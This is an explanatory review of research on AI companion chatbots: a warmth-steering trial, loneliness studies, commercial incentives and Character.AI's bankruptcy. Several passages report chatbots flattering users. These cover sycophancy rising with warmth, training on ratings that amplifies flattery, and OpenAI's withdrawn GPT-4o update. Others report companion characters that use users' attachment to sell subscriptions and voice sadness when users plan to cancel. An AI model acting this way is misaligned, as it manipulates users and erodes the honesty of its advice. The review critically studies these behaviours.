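The British trial offers some evidence, because participants liked the warmer versions more but did not find them more helpful. The difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points out of 100, well within the margin of error. Participants also preferred moderate warmth to the warmest setting, a pattern Kirk and colleagues compare to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause. Appeal peaked at about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (the unmodified model) to 1 (the warmest version in the trial), and the median model released in 2025 was already at 0.28.

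The team turned all the relationship-seeking features up and down together, so the trial can't show which ones people liked. They may have enjoyed the humour and merely tolerated the claims of lived experience. If so, a law against the most extravagant claims of feeling might barely reduce most users' enjoyment.

Close attachment does not seem to require a belief that the machine can feel. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) reanalysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who used chatbots socially, three-quarters of whom named a general-purpose model as their companion. They statistically grouped respondents with similar answers into five profiles, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. Practical motives and companionship went together, and people could reach deep companionship without believing the AI had a mind. Everyone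 in the sample already used AI socially, so the study cannot show what first draws people in, but it suggests that usefulness is part of the attraction even for the most attached.

What people want may also depend on where they live. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries talked freely with a chatbot designed to be more or less human-like. The more human-like versions increased anthropomorphism in every country but increased engagement or trust only in some, and a design choice that helped in one country could backfire in another.

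Three of the four authors work at Google Research, and their conclusion that human-like design carries no uniform risk is convenient for a company that sells chatbots. Still, Gallup's survey also suggests large national differences. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of Poles, according to Gault. Neither measure is quite a preference for human-like features, but together they are a reason not to assume that the British results hold in China or the United States.

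How people react to a chatbot also depends on whether they take part in the conversation or read it afterwards. *CompanionSim* (2026) generated 2,240 artificial conversations between people and chatbots, covering 16 chatbot behaviours, and had raters judge how likeable and trustworthy the chatbot was. The raters tended to dislike companionship behaviours, whereas participants in the British trial enjoyed a moderate amount of them in their own conversations. Legislators and judges mostly encounter companions through transcripts, often of the worst cases, so they may underestimate how much ordinary users like them.

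## Whether the companions that users like do them good

At the end of the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. Enjoyment is enough for many products, such as films. But people often turn to AI companions because they feel lonely or upset, and they presumably hope the help will outlast the conversation.

Users cannot easily judge whether a companion chatbot does them good. They know whether a conversation was pleasant, but they cannot observe how lonely they would have been after a month without the app. Researchers can estimate this with a randomized trial, in which they assign people at random to different chatbots or to none. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

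### Setting the dose of warmth

To test warmth, Kirk and colleagues needed versions of one chatbot that differed, as far as possible, only in relationship-seeking. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a language model's behaviour in a chosen direction while the model runs.

Llama-3.1-70B, the model in the trial, processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. The team assembled about 16,000 examples in which the same message had two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. An optimization procedure then searched for a single vector v. Adding v to the activations at layer 31 had to make the relationship-seeking reply more probable, and subtracting v had to make it less probable. During a conversation, the software changes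 the activations h at that layer to

h′ = h + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as it normally does. It is warmest at λ = 1 and coldest at λ = −1, and the trial also used the two halfway doses, 0.5 and −0.5.

Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can persuade a chatbot to ignore them. When the team simulated users who demanded a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models following written instructions moved by about four points. Steering had little effect on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. But sycophancy rose along with warmth, so people with a warmer chatbot probably also got more flattery, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

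Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five doses, with about 400 people per dose. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters, such as health and relationships, or debated British policy, and whether the chatbot had memory of earlier sessions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday.

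Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues drew them from the same pool as the people who had a month of sessions, but did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Comparisons between the studies are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

### When liking and wanting come apart

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. People usually want what they like, but some people, such as some gamblers, keep pursuing a thing that gives them less and less pleasure. A company that treats return visits as a sign of satisfaction would count these people as satisfied.

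Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking users after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, which is how sad users felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. They also asked how likely users were to seek AI companionship in future.

The warmer versions' lead for being engaging shrank from 11 points to 4. Slightly more than half of the change came from people getting to like the colder versions, which gained 0.19 points per session. The rest came from people tiring of the warmer ones, which lost 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points over the month.

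The signs of wanting, including interest in future AI companionship, moved in the opposite direction. Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warmer versions. It rose by about 2 points a week in every group, slightly faster with more warmth. Attachment, like appeal, peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5, whereas larger doses of most addictive drugs usually create more dependence.

Kirk and colleagues reject a comparison with good marriages, in which excitement can fade as attachment grows too, because people in a good relationship should also feel increasingly understood. In the trial, participants using warmer versions felt more understood at first, but this feeling fell by 1.7 points a week across all groups, and faster with more warmth.

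This is a reasonable answer, but the evidence that wanting increased is weaker than the averages make it look. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people are often a little sad when something they moderately enjoyed ends. The team also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot after the last survey, and 44% did. The odds of this were about twice as high as after a single session. However, users of the warmer versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of the colder ones, partly because many people said goodbye even to the coldest version.

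The team then sorted participants by how their own ratings had changed:

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18% |
| Liking rose but wanting did not | 14% |
| Wanting rose but liking fell | 23% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the last group as showing signals of dependency, but the 23% is not an estimate of how many people were clinically dependent. The method places everyone in one of four groups, so random variation in the ratings would put some people in this one even if the chatbot had no effect. The difference between doses is more informative, since random variation should affect all doses alike. For every 23 people who got a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, one more person ended up wanting it more while liking it less. If they also discussed personal matters instead of policy, as companion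 users typically do, it was one more for every 11.

### A month of conversation and well-being

Before and after the four weeks, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

The warmer versions did not improve either score. The estimated effect was zero standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). An improvement of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average person ahead of roughly another 4% of the population, so any average effect of warmth over a month is probably very small. The trial can't exclude larger effects on particular kinds of people, or effects that take a year to appear.

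Participants felt about 2.5 points better straight after talking to a warmer chatbot than after talking to a colder one, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The policy debaters were somewhat better off than people who'd had only one session, while those who discussed personal matters were no better or worse off. Kirk and colleagues tentatively conclude that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that participants could have spent on something more useful.

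Warmth had larger effects on what people believed. The warmer versions moved users about 14 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. They also made AI in general seem 11 points more conscious to users and raised their belief that it really is conscious by 5 points, although most participants still thought it is not.

### Compared with what?

Most of these results compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, so they don't show how either compares with having no chatbot. A companion might help more than doing nothing but less than a phone call to a friend.

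Other trials used different comparisons. A joint trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab varied how people used ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025). A University of British Columbia (UBC) team led by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li compared a supportive chatbot with a human stranger (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Zhao, Wang and colleagues took AI away from people who already used it (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026).

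| Trial | People | What chance decided | Length | Average effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Dose of warmth, topic and memory | 4 weeks | No effect of warmth on social health, which includes loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Text or one of two voices; free, personal or impersonal topics | 4 weeks | No significant difference between conditions |
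| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference |
| UBC | 296 first-year students | Chatbot, fellow student or one-sentence journal | 2 weeks | Fell only with the fellow student |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | No AI assistants for 14 days or for one day | 2 weeks | 0.10 standard deviations lower after 14 days |

The OpenAI and MIT trial asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, using text, a businesslike voice or an emotionally expressive voice. Those assigned to personal topics got a daily prompt, such as to reflect on what they were most grateful for. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users when time spent was equal. The revised abstract instead reports no significant effects of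 any assigned condition, although both the chatbot and its users behaved differently across conditions.

Every participant in that trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it. Average loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, but the team warned that holidays or the change of season could have caused the drop.

Guingrich and Graziano did include a group without a chatbot. They asked one group to chat with Replika for ten minutes a day for 21 days and the other to play games such as Wordle. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations. The British trial ruled out effects several times smaller than that.

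The Replika group expressed more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but not after three. It is unclear whether this increase was a benefit. The chatbot may have made people more sociable, or reminded them of something it could not provide.

Participants who saw Replika as more human tended to think it had helped their relationships with friends and family. But their scores on a separate scale of social health were no better than other people's. By this measure at least, users' belief that a companion has helped them is poor evidence that it has. Testimonials from devoted users have the same weakness, because people who see a companion as more human are also more likely to believe it has improved their lives.

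The UBC trial compared a chatbot with a stronger alternative, texting another person. The participants were students in their first semester, a time when many people are lonely. For two weeks, some chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen first-year student or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, and chatting with Sam left students in a less negative mood than journaling did. But after the two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, and Sam had reduced loneliness no more than the journal had.

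Li suspects that the difference comes from the chance to give something back, since students were more likely to respond in kind to a person's care than to Sam's. A simpler explanation is that participants paired with a random student at their university gained an acquaintance over two weeks of daily messages, one who might also know people worth meeting. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that the human pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations.

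These are fair objections to the claim that texting a person is inherently better than texting a machine. They are a weaker defense of the chatbot, because it also did no better than a one-sentence journal.

### Relief that does not build up

De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, is more optimistic about companions, partly because of experiments run with colleagues. In these, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness in the moment about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos or writing a journal. The main reason seemed to be that users felt heard. Over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after each conversation, but the relief did not accumulate.

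A temporary benefit can still be valuable. A painkiller that works for four hours is worth having even though it doesn't heal the injury, but its value depends on what the patient does in that time and whether they put off seeing a doctor. Similarly, a companion that gets someone through a bad night could be useful even if it leaves them as lonely as before, unless it becomes a reason not to call anyone.

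De Freitas also cites one trial with a more lasting result. College students who used a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks reported better emotional and general well-being, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students without the app. The comparison students received no alternative activity, so some of the gain may have come from taking part in a wellness programme. Still, the trial is a reason not to generalise the disappointing results to every design. Kirk and colleagues similarly note that their own trial tested a general-purpose model for emotional support, not one that developers had trained for therapy.

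### Taking ChatGPT away

A trial that gives people a chatbot can only study its effect on new users or on people following researchers' instructions. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI services away from people who already used them. They recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. A browser extension then blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and one day in the other.

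Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time if abstaining had no effect. The group also had more in-person contact and felt better supported. Participants did not work longer hours without AI, and their mood and broader well-being did not improve.

This study is mostly about practical use. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the result can't show that companionship makes people lonelier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT replaces small occasions for contact, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In about 8% of written answers, participants described turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought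 from AI. Companions might replace more contact than ChatGPT does because they offer company, or less if their users already had few people to turn to.

The findings call for caution even about practical use. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who stood to earn $80 for abstaining may have felt inclined to report that it did them good. More of the 14-day group finished the study, 86% against 74%. The team also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which left out those who valued it most.

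Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. This is a little puzzling too, because the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use by then. The break may have started social habits that lasted. Part of the effect may also come from how people answered the questions.

### Why long surveys are hard to read

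All of these trials lasted six weeks or less, but companions are meant to be used for years. To study longer periods, researchers usually have to observe what people choose to do.

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. They found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and vice versa. Folk told 404 Media that this was "suggestive of a negative feedback loop" but cautioned against calling it a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both. Folk also compared chatbots to "social junk food", which is pleasant at the time but may not nourish people as human relationships do.

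Lonely people are more likely to choose a companion, so users may be lonelier than non-users even if companions don't cause loneliness, just as people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't. Repeated surveys help, because researchers can compare people who were equally lonely in January and check whether the heavier chatbot users among them were lonelier in April. But this comparison can't account for anything the surveys didn't ask about. For example, someone whose relationship is failing in January might already be confiding in a chatbot at night without yet feeling unusually lonely. If their partner has moved out by April and they feel very lonely as a result, researchers would see chatbot use followed by loneliness that it didn't cause.

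The error can also make companions look better than they are. If people install the app during the worst month of their year, many will feel better three months later whether or not it helped.

The same difficulty affects the best-known finding from the OpenAI and MIT trial. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers randomly assigned only the topic and mode of conversation, and participants chose how long to talk. They averaged about five minutes a day, though some spent about one minute and one person spent about 28. The finding about heavy use is therefore correlational, even though it comes from an experiment, and lonelier people may have talked for longer.

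*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying the people the public debate is about. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users in the United States, and 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more engaged at the start tended to remain so, and sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being. This held for how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

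The team attributed most of the link to less time with other people. It estimated this with two steps. Users whose interaction with chatbots was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. One standard deviation more time with people, in turn, went with well-being about 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through human contact:

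0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

This is a very small amount. The direction of the first step is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only in the second survey, at the same time as the later chatbot use. Someone who sees few people may talk to characters for that reason. Engagement in the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being a year later once the analysis controlled for engagement in the second.

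Another problem is that 63% of participants dropped out. Most had left Prolific, the recruitment site, but the heaviest users and those with higher well-being at the start were also less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences statistically, but this can account only for reasons for leaving that appear in their data.

Still, the study, like the deactivation trial, suggests that AI takes some of the time that people would otherwise spend together. Zhao and colleagues have the stronger design, but their evidence is mostly about practical use. Zhang and colleagues studied committed users of companions, with a design that cannot establish cause. The British trial found no loss of social health from warmer chatbots, but participants talked to them for at most ten minutes a day, so the conversations could displace little time with other people.

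### What the averages hide

The findings of brief relief and unchanged loneliness are compatible because the studies measured different things. De Freitas's experiments measured how lonely people felt at that moment, while most of the longer trials used versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks people how often they feel, for example, that "there is no one I can turn to" or "no one really knows me well." A good conversation with Sam or Replika can lift someone's mood without changing those answers, because the user has the same friends as before. The scale was designed to measure relationships with people, which could bias it against companions. But a user who felt that the companion knew them well could say so on the scale, and on average users didn't become less lonely by that measure.

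The survey by Sahandi and Banks fits this account. Users with closer bonds to their AI felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly associated with their general loneliness. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the bond changed how cared for, connected or lonely users felt.

An average effect near zero can also combine gains for some users with losses for others. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. If even a fraction of them are right, the app has a very large benefit that a loneliness scale would hardly register. But the figure comes from users' own accounts and does not show how many people the app left worse off.

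Nobody can yet predict who will benefit from a companion. Dunn, who was also the senior author of the UBC trial, thinks companions could be valuable for people who are more isolated than students, such as elderly adults, because students have many other chances to meet someone. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. Guingrich and Graziano split their Replika group into 31 more vulnerable people and 47 less vulnerable ones, based on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures. The two groups reported about the same effect on their social lives. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference, but the result doesn't support the common assumption that vulnerable users are always affected most.

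The trials also provide the least evidence about the people who like companions most. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, only 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. Evidently, most people who use a companion because a researcher asked them to are not very attached to it. The effect on someone who sought one out could be better or worse.

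A deactivation trial among regular users of Replika or Character.AI would test this more directly. Researchers would have to pay people to give up a companion that some would miss badly, and the most attached might refuse any sum a university could offer.

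## How emotional engagement earns money

Companies earn money from AI companions when users come back, pay or look at advertisements, whether or not the conversations help them. Visits and payments can be counted every day, while benefits to users are much harder to measure, so companies tend to base product decisions on what they can count. Enough of these decisions can change how a chatbot talks to users, even if nobody intends to exploit lonely people.

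### From the revenue model to the reply

A company that sells subscriptions needs its users to keep renewing, while one that sells advertising needs them to view ads. Managers then give product teams a number to improve, such as daily users, minutes per day, or the share of new users who are still active after a month.

Teams often do this with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions, and keep the version that scores better. A team might send "I missed you" to half of the users who have been away for three days. If 12% of them return that day, compared with 10% of the others (both figures are invented), the team keeps the message. The test doesn't measure whether the extra users felt charmed, lonely or guilty.

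In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success and said it cared more about whether users leave having done what they came for. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This is a better measure than hours, but in the British trial the wish to return sometimes grew while enjoyment fell. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT set staff a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

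### How training on ratings produces flattery

Commercial pressure can also reach the model itself through training. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer a flattering reply to a plain one of equal quality. Under the rule that links ratings to scores, this slight preference gives the flattering reply a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. Let β be the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to the original model. The chatbot that best balances high scores against this penalty follows this rule, where r is a reply's score:

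new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply over the plain one by e^(0.2/0.05), or about 55. A model that used to flatter half the time would now do so about 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training usually stops short of the optimum, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can make a chatbot flatter users much more often.

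People seem to prefer replies that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed comparisons of replies, of the kind developers use for training, and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

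*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on how sycophancy affects users. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not. Those with the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied on these ratings would have kept the version that gave worse advice. However, the experiments measured reactions soon after the conversation, and the appeal of flattery might fade, as the appeal of warmth did over a month in the British trial.

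OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows how testing and training can reinforce each other. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that a new signal from users' clicks had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in standard evaluations, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people in the A/B tests were also more likely to return to the new version each day.

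Users noticed this update because its flattery was so crude. A milder version with the same effect on return visits might have stayed.

### Subscriptions, purchases, advertising and data

An extra hour of conversation always costs the company some computing, but what the company gains from it depends on the revenue model.

| Source of income | What the company needs | What an extra hour brings in |
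|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Users who keep renewing | Nothing directly |
| In-app purchases | Moments when users will pay for something | Another chance to sell |
| Advertising | Attention, and information about the user | More advertisements |
| Training data | Many conversations, preferably rated | Material for improving the model |

In an example with invented figures, a company charges $10 a month and spends 10 cents on computing for each hour of conversation. One user talks for 10 hours a month and another for 90. The company then drops the fee and earns 15 cents an hour from advertising instead.

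| | Light user, 10 hours | Heavy user, 90 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit from subscription | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| Monthly profit from advertising | $0.50 | $4.50 |

The company makes nine times as much from the light user as from the heavy one if it sells subscriptions, but the ratio reverses if it sells advertising, which gives it a reason to prolong every conversation. That incentive lasts only while an hour of advertising brings in more than an hour of computing costs. At 8 cents an hour, the company would lose money on every user, and it would lose the most on its heaviest users.

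A subscription company still profits from attachment, because attached users renew. If the heavy user stays for 20 months and the light user for two, the company makes $20 from the first and $18 from the second. The ideal customer would stay for 20 months but talk for only 10 hours a month, for a total profit of $180. A flat fee therefore weakens the incentive to encourage heavy use, but the company still gains if users find it hard to leave.

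In-app purchases depend more on how much the user cares about the character at the time of sale than on how many hours they spend using the app. Someone who thinks of the companion as a partner may buy it clothes or furniture, so a small number of very attached users can provide much of the income.

Advertising has become more important for general-purpose assistants. In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to show advertisements on ChatGPT's free tier. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, argues that advertising makes attachment profitable because attached users talk for longer and reveal intimate facts that make advertisements easier to target. Attachment also makes it harder to switch to a competitor. People stay on a social network partly because their friends are there. Chatbots lack this advantage, but a user's bond with a particular character or model can have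 the same effect.

OpenAI has promised to label advertisements clearly and keep them separate from ChatGPT's replies. This may stop advertisers from influencing what a reply recommends, but longer conversations will still be worth more to the company. Goutbeek expects commercial pressure to erode such promises, as it did at Facebook. The forecast is based on social media because nobody has yet compared a chatbot's manner before and after it started carrying advertising.

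### How companion apps charge for closeness

Companies rarely publish their A/B tests, but outsiders can inspect the apps. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. From a list of more than 130 apps, they picked the five with the most users among those that simulate relationships and let users customise a character.

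Following a script, one researcher created an account on each app, explored the free features, and then bought in-app currency and a subscription. The researcher also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications would arrive. Two people then independently annotated recordings of each app's free and paid features. They looked for human-like design and for "dark patterns", interfaces that benefit the company at the user's expense by distorting choices or information.

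The team counted 276 dark patterns, many of which concerned money. Apps hid what a subscription included or made the "subscribe" button large and the way to decline a small X. The team also counted 171 instances of human-like design, most often suggestions that the character had emotions, desires or other inner states. Each app combined the relationship with payment or repeated use in its own way:

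| App | Instances of human-like design | How the app used the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Paradot | 58 | Told the user that the character was forming memories, then asked for an upgrade before showing them |
| Replika | 51 | Placed the character behind the subscription offer and had it react warmly to purchases |
| Nomi | 25 | Required a subscription to create more companions |
| HiWaifu | 19 | Played a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opened a chat |
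| Linky | 18 | Unlocked more "intimacy" as the user's relationship with a character rose through levels |

Each of the five apps had its own currency, which can obscure how much real money a user is spending. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users some of it as a reward for opening the app each day, and Linky displayed this reward on the subscription screen. Linky also let users spend currency on random draws of cards, some rarer than others. Paradot charged more for white skin than for any other skin tone. When the researcher told the characters of plans to cancel and delete the app, most expressed sadness or asked for an explanation.

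Replika's subscription screen is the clearest example of using a user's relationship with a character to sell a subscription. Showing the character there makes subscribing feel like a decision about the character, and declining may feel unkind. It doesn't help the user understand what the subscription includes.

The counts are inexact because annotators disagreed about 12% of cases in an open-ended category of dark patterns, often over whether ordinary marketing had become manipulative. The audit also covers a new user's experience in November 2025, so it could miss tactics that appear after months of use. It can't show how much money these tactics brought in.

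### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI had millions of users and still went bankrupt, which makes it a useful test of the idea that attachment earns money. The Kentucky Attorney General, in a suit against the company, put its audience at more than 20 million monthly users, while iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) gives 12 million at the time of the bankruptcy. Goutbeek cites an average of 93 minutes of conversation per user per day.

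Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls a "hackquisition". Google hired the founders and licensed the technology, as McKim (2026) explains in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, but did not buy the company. The price reflects the value of AI researchers and their models more than income from people's attachment to characters.

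Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described the company's finances in a declaration to the bankruptcy court. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports on the declaration, and *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the figures. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026 it cost $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month, and salaries and benefits added about $2.5 million a month. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, and the most the company earned from all sources in a month was $5.3 million, less than its average monthly computing bill in 2026.

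With 20 million monthly users, computing in 2026 cost about 35 cents per user per month, and revenue in the best month was about 27 cents per user. At the standard price of $9.99, $2.8 million a month corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of users. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different dates, but they suggest that nearly everyone used the app without subscribing.

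The company tried both to cut costs and to earn more from free users. It moved to cheaper chips and switched from developing its own models from scratch to adapting models that other developers had published. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes an app full of advertisements and quotes a user who found the new model generic and "lobotomized". So the company may have weakened the attachment it was trying to sell. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In September, Disney hired the company's previous chief executive, who took many of the technical staff along.

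On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind down the platform if it couldn't find a buyer to run it. According to Koebler, the company acknowledged in court filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs.

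The company announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform, including the brand, the AI models and the user accounts, with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the buyer is backed by an investment fund, Octave Fund I, and the cash part of the bid is $24.7 million. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. As of 5 December neither sale was final. Judge Brendan Shannon had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

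The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of user data on the proposed terms, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company replies that it is not selling data to a data buyer. It says chat histories will move with the platform so that users can continue their conversations, but the accounts of users under 18 will not move.

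Keeping the histories helps users, because a companion would have no memory without them. It also gives the buyer something a new competitor would lack. Still, the bid is low. The News International reports about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors. Even if the buyer wanted only the other 19 million or so, it would be bidding about $1.70 per account.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is good evidence that a large and devoted audience does not guarantee a profit when most people pay nothing and every conversation costs money. It is much weaker evidence that attachment cannot be profitable, because Character.AI also faced lawsuits, lost its founders to Google and stopped letting minors chat freely, while other companion apps were growing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts mobile revenue from companion apps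 at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the same quarter of 2023. Judging by its best month, Character.AI contributed at most about $16 million of that. These figures do not account for costs, so some of the other apps may also be losing money.

Richer companies can wait longer for AI to become profitable. Koebler argues that many AI companies have similar costs, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to raise new money, while Meta and Google can pay for AI with their advertising income. Companies that are losing money still have an incentive to increase engagement. Character.AI introduced advertising and in-app purchases while it was losing money, and both earn a company more when each person uses its app more.

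### Rules against engagement rewards

Some states restrict the rewards that keep users coming back. Idaho and Nebraska, for example, forbid providers to give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals in order to increase engagement. In experiments, animals keep pressing a lever longer after the food stops if it used to arrive unpredictably, and people seem to behave similarly. Slot machines rely on the same effect. An early version of California's SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards for users of any age, but legislators removed the provision before passing the bill.

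Linky's random card draws are the most obvious target for such a rule when the user is a minor, but it probably wouldn't cover many of the other tactics in the audit. Daily rewards are predictable, and so are relationship levels that rise by a known number of points for each task. The rule also doesn't cover Replika's subscription screen. A character that is usually cool and occasionally affectionate might hold someone's interest much as a slot machine does, but a court would have to stretch the words "points or similar rewards" to include affection. The bans are easy to understand and place little burden on honest providers, but they address features borrowed from games more than the relationship itself.

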